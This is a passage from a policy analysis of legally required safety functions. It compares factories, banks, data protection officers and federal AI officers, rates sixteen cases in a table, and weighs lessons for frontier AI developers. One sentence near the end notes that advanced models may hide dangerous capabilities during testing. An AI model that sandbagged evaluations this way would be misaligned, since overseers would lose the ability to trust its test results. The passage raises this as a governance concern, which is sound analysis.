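Eighteen months later, even some of the largest agencies had no publicly known officer. In October 2026, GovCIO's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* listed the post as "unknown" at the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, and Housing and Urban Development, and at the Social Security Administration. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump has ordered agencies to use instead of AI.) The federal cybersecurity agency's first chief AI officer had resigned in February 2025, and GovCIO could not identify a successor. Seven other agencies, including the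 State Department and NASA, had only an acting officer.

Agencies may have filled some of these posts without announcing it. GovCIO had to compile its list from agency websites, compliance plans and LinkedIn profiles, and in two cases the profile gave a different job from the agency's plan. The central list had made vacancies easy to spot, and restoring it would cost almost nothing.

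## When mandates change what companies do

Governments have often required safety functions by law, but few have found out whether these made anyone safer. The table rates each case on the five stages. "Reached" means most of the organisations studied got that far, and "partly reached" means only some did, or they went only part of the way. "Unknown" means there is too little good public evidence to tell. The entries are judgements, and several are borderline.

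| Case | Written into law | Post filled | Resources given | Authority given | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Partly reached | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Not reached | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chinese AI companies | Reached | Partly reached | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
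| Western AI developers' own roles | Partly reached | Partly reached | Partly reached | Partly reached | Unknown |
| Bangladeshi committees, state enforcement | Reached | Partly reached | Unknown | Not reached | Unknown |
| Bangladeshi committees, buyers' enforcement | Reached | Reached | Partly reached | Not reached | Partly reached |
| Chinese safety departments | Reached | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
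| South Korean safety departments, large companies | Reached | Reached | Partly reached | Partly reached | Unknown |
| Oregon's committees | Reached | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ontario's committees | Reached | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly reached |
| British union safety representatives | Partly reached | Partly reached | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| EU workplace safety specialists | Reached | Partly reached | Unknown | Not reached | Unknown |
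| EU data protection officers | Reached | Partly reached | Partly reached | Partly reached | Unknown |
| Twitter's privacy order | Reached | Partly reached | Partly reached | Partly reached | Partly reached |
| Silicon Valley Bank's risk officer | Reached | Partly reached | Unknown | Unknown | Not reached |
| AI officers in US agencies | Reached | Partly reached | Partly reached | Unknown | Unknown |

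The duty is firmly in law in 12 of the 16 rows, but only three have evidence of even a partial effect on safety. The effect is unknown in another 12, usually because researchers and officials counted posts or asked people about them without measuring harm. No case fully reached the resources or authority stage.

### Outside pressure and precise duties

Outside checks with consequences have the best support of the six proposed conditions. In the Bangladeshi experiment, the same law covered both groups of factories, but committees became more active where buyers closely checked the work and could suspend the factory. Boudreau also cites a study of the clothing company Gap, in which a failing audit grade improved suppliers' compliance if it came with the threat of fewer orders. South Korean companies hired safety staff before the law that could imprison their executives took effect. X Corp.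 seems to have rebuilt Twitter's privacy programme under repeated outside assessments.

Silicon Valley Bank also had outside supervisors, who saw its problems but did not force it to fix them. Local inspectors in China can impose penalties but have good reasons not to. Both cases suggest that a penalty must be credible to have much effect. The badly managed Bangladeshi factories are a more serious counterexample, because they faced the same credible threat as the others and hardly improved.

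Precise duties seem to help mainly by giving the enforcer something to check. Bangladesh's law specified quarterly meetings and risk assessments, which the buyers could turn into a schedule with deadlines. Twitter's order was specific enough for employees to recognise an instruction that might violate it. But most Bangladeshi factories under government supervision ignored the same law, and some European data protection officers still lack the independence that the law explicitly guarantees them.

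Rules can also be too precise. Coglianese and Lazer contrast a Massachusetts rule asking companies for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals with a federal rule on chemical accidents that lists eight kinds of operating procedure. Inspectors struggle to apply the first kind of wording consistently, while the second can prevent managers from adapting to their own plant. Some regulators combine a general binding rule with detailed guidance that companies may depart from, and the EU's AI Act and its code work roughly this way.

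### Authority and protected resources

Authority over releases or production is important for AI, but there is less evidence than one might expect that internal teams need it to change what companies do. Bangladesh's safety committees made factories slightly safer without gaining any detectable power over safety policy. Twitter's security staff also had no veto, but they kept an outside journalist from getting direct access to user data.

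In both cases, however, safety required little sacrifice. Workers needed gloves and machine guards, and the journalist could get the information another way. The Bangladeshi committees did not speed up expensive building repairs, and Twitter's staff lost the argument when their advice would have delayed a launch. Delaying a frontier model is much more like repairing a building than buying gloves, so authority probably matters more at AI developers than the factory results imply. Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos-class models fits this view, though its chief executive may have wanted the delay anyway. China's ethics committees have the strongest formal power of any function in the table, but there is no public record of one using it against a leading developer.

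The case for protected resources rests mainly on examples where resources were lacking. OpenAI reportedly never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, and Ernst & Young could not assess Twitter's privacy programme without staff there to help. Some outside data protection officers have too many clients to do much for any of them.

The Bangladeshi committees are evidence against this condition, since they improved after four members had two days of training and the buyers paid attention for some months. The resources a safety function needs depend on its job. A committee can inspect machine guards in a few paid hours, but a team testing a frontier model needs chips that other managers want for training or for serving customers. Even a large budget gives that team little protection if those managers can take it back.

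### Competent managers and staff who can speak

Enforcement worked mainly in the better-managed half of the Bangladeshi factories. Ontario's law likewise reduced injuries where managers and workers were both somewhat sympathetic to running safety jointly. These results suggest that mandates may do least at the companies that most need them, though other differences between the companies may explain part of the pattern.

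A safety function needs competent managers who also want it to work, and technical skill does not guarantee that they will. Worker representation fell short even in Britain's safety-conscious chemical industry, and OpenAI was exceptionally good at building models when it dissolved its Superalignment team.

Protected channels for staff have the least direct evidence of changing what companies do, because no case isolates their effect. Boudreau cites research finding that workers report fewer injuries when they are more likely to be punished for it. Former employees supplied much of what outsiders know about Twitter's missing privacy controls, so a channel is valuable to a regulator even if it does not change the company directly.

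However, worker representatives in Bangladesh did not report speaking more in meetings, although safety improved. Boudreau also describes two studies that found European laws on worker representation on company boards had very limited effects on firms and workers. A board seat is different from protection against dismissal, so those studies are only indirect evidence about whistleblowers.

### Assigning responsibility at 708 workplaces

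Research on workplace diversity offers a better test of internal structures than most safety research does. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) studied 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. It combined employers' annual federal workforce reports with a survey of when each employer had adopted various diversity programmes, then compared each workplace with itself over time, allowing for national trends.

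Some employers made a person or group responsible for diversity, through a full-time post, a committee drawn from different departments, or an affirmative action plan with an officer and yearly goals. Others tried to change managers' attitudes through training. The study estimates how the share of managers from each group changed at the average workplace that adopted each programme. After employers set up a committee, white women rose from 23.0% to 26.2% of managers, black women from 1.4% to 1.8%, and black men from 2.0% to 2.2%. Full-time posts also brought gains for all three groups. Training left white women's share unchanged and slightly reduced black women's, from 1.7% to 1.6%.

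Diversity training had better results for white women at employers that had also made someone responsible for diversity. Kalev and colleagues explain this with Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling. If everyone shares a goal but it is nobody's main responsibility, managers neglect it when they have production quotas and budgets to meet.

The affirmative action plan, which federal rules required of government contractors, brought the smallest gains of the three responsibility structures. A structure may therefore do less when a government requires it than when an employer chooses it. But federal compliance reviews were associated with about 8% higher odds that a manager was a white woman, and a similar increase in the odds that a manager was a black man. Holding a government contract alone had no such benefit once the analysis accounted for the plan. This supports outside checks as well as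 internal responsibility.

The comparison controls for lasting differences between employers, but a new chief executive could both create a committee and promote more women. Diversity is also easier to measure than safety, because an employer can count its managers every year.

### When to regulate through a firm's own management

Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation for industries whose companies differ from one another or change over time, since a rule that fits today's technology may not fit next year's. Frontier AI has few companies, but it meets this condition because its technology keeps changing.

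The regulator still has to decide whether to require companies to look for hazards, to act on what they find, or both. A duty to act can discourage companies from looking. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a company sees a 10% chance that studying its processes will reveal a change worth $1 million. The study has an expected value of $100,000, so the company will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a hazard that the regulator forces the company to spend $2 million fixing. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, so the company would not do the study even if it were free.

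Corvane, the hypothetical AI developer, would face the same incentive if its own tests could block a profitable release. A law that makes developers keep their promises therefore also needs to require thorough testing. Otherwise, developers will gain by promising and testing less.

Requiring companies to look for safety improvements can be enough to get them made when the improvements save money. Massachusetts required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. About 80% of surveyed facilities reported implementing at least some of the projects they had identified. An AI developer may similarly fix a fault that annoys customers even if no law pushes it to, but it has less commercial reason to fix one that might contribute to a rare disaster.

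In 2000–01, officials reviewed 47 American meat plants in depth and found significant violations of the hazard-planning rules at 44 of them, usually because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Inspectors stationed at the plants could check whether a company followed its plan but generally lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Officials in two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review every plan.

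Salmonella contamination nevertheless fell by roughly 10% to 60% after the rules took effect, depending on the type of meat. Illnesses from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after comparisons, and the government had also introduced limits on bacteria in meat, so the plans may account for only part of the declines. Coglianese and Crum cite later studies linking such rules to less foodborne illness and less toxic pollution, but warn that good results are never guaranteed.

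The meat rules show that real improvement is possible even when compliance is imperfect. However, laboratories could measure Salmonella directly, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

### Objections to mandates

The most common complaint about mandates is that they produce paperwork. Kalev and Dobbin's *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders* tracked more than 800 firms over more than three decades and found that "paper" policies often had adverse effects. South Korean companies prepared files to protect their bosses, and some Bangladeshi factories sent buyers false or misleading records. But the enforcement that led to the false records in Bangladesh also led many more committees to assess their factory's risks. Companies are most tempted to rely on paperwork when the enforcer checks nothing else, so visits and private interviews with staff are a better response than abandoning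 the mandate.

A safety officer may also give line managers an excuse to stop thinking about safety. The diversity research is reassuring, since Kalev and Dobbin found that task forces and programmes led by managers were very effective. Both the EU's code and the three lines model, as Schuett describes it, keep the people who run the business responsible for its risks. The objection applies much more strongly to a law that creates a safety post without saying who must act on its advice.

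Legislators might also fix a structure before anyone knows which one works. That risk is a good reason not to prescribe the number of testers or the membership of every committee, but a weaker reason to require nothing, because a law can require independent review of a release and still let the company decide how to conduct it. Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules because companies can keep updating their plans as AI changes.

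That freedom also lets companies lower their standards. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments between versions of their safety frameworks without a clear justification. A flexible mandate therefore needs a record of what changed and why, because without one outsiders struggle to tell sensible revisions from lowered standards.

Critics could accept all these replies and still argue that liability or outside audit would do more. Liability leaves companies free to choose their own precautions and makes them pay if they choose badly. Coglianese and Lazer consider it sometimes inadequate by itself, and it is weak against catastrophic risk because a company cannot pay for damage greater than its assets. The response of large South Korean companies to the threat of punishment suggests that liability can still work well alongside a mandate.

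Outside auditors are more independent than internal staff, and an audit is probably worth more than an internal safety role that nobody checks. But auditors need help from people inside the company, and Coglianese and Lazer point out that the regulator has to judge the auditor as well as the company. A competent internal team would make an outside audit cheaper and more informative, which is an argument for requiring both.

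### How far factory evidence carries over to AI

Evidence from other industries is probably a better guide to how mandates fail at AI companies than to how much they help. An empty post, or an officer with no time for the job, is much the same problem in a factory, a bank or an AI company. The benefits of a working committee depend far more on the kind of danger it is meant to control.

There are also few frontier developers. The American rule on hazardous chemicals covered more than 25,000 facilities when Coglianese and Lazer wrote, while the European Commission sent its first AI safety requests to about ten companies. A regulator can study ten companies closely, which should make symbolic compliance easier to detect than across thousands of facilities.

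The effect of a mandate on AI developers, however, would be much harder to measure. The Bangladeshi experiment had 84 factories and still produced many imprecise estimates. A trial that randomly assigned 12 developers to two groups of six could detect only an enormous effect, and the developers would differ so much that one unusual company could determine the result. Evidence on AI mandates will therefore have to come largely from case studies, inspections and tests of the models.

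Clothing factories can learn from frequent minor injuries, whereas the worst AI accidents may be rare and irreversible. Stelling and colleagues note that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents. Chemical safety is a closer comparison to AI than clothing factories are, because major explosions and leaks are also rare. Damage claims in the American chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the workplace rule on chemical hazards was introduced only in 1992, so it may not explain the whole decline.

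AI developers are still working out how to find and measure their most serious hazards, whereas a factory safety committee can see a missing machine guard and knows how to replace it. All 12 companies in the SaferAI study scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would still have scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, about half the equivalent figure for governance. Lawmakers can therefore require sound reporting lines modelled on those in banks, but they have no reliable test for loss of control to adopt from another industry. Advanced models may even hide dangerous capabilities during testing.

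Skilled people are also scarce. South Korea's small businesses struggled to hire safety experts, and AI developers, auditors and regulators would all compete for a much smaller group. Gomez and colleagues suggest a partial solution. Audits of a model's behaviour need AI safety specialists, but ordinary computer security auditors can do much of the work on access controls and monitoring, and governance auditors have established methods for checking who can stop a release. Developers and regulators could save the specialists for questions only they can answer.

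The largest difference may be how much companies lose by delaying. Boudreau found no detectable loss of productivity from stronger committees, whereas Anthropic's chief executive believes that holding back a model probably lost the company a significant part of its lead. Several developers also judge their risks relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. A government can reduce the disadvantage of delaying by imposing the same duty on every developer that sells in its market, much as the Bangladeshi buyers applied one programme to all their suppliers. It has less influence over developers that sell elsewhere, and Gomez and colleagues cite evidence that the American and Chinese governments expect to manage AI risks as they arise rather than restrict development in advance.
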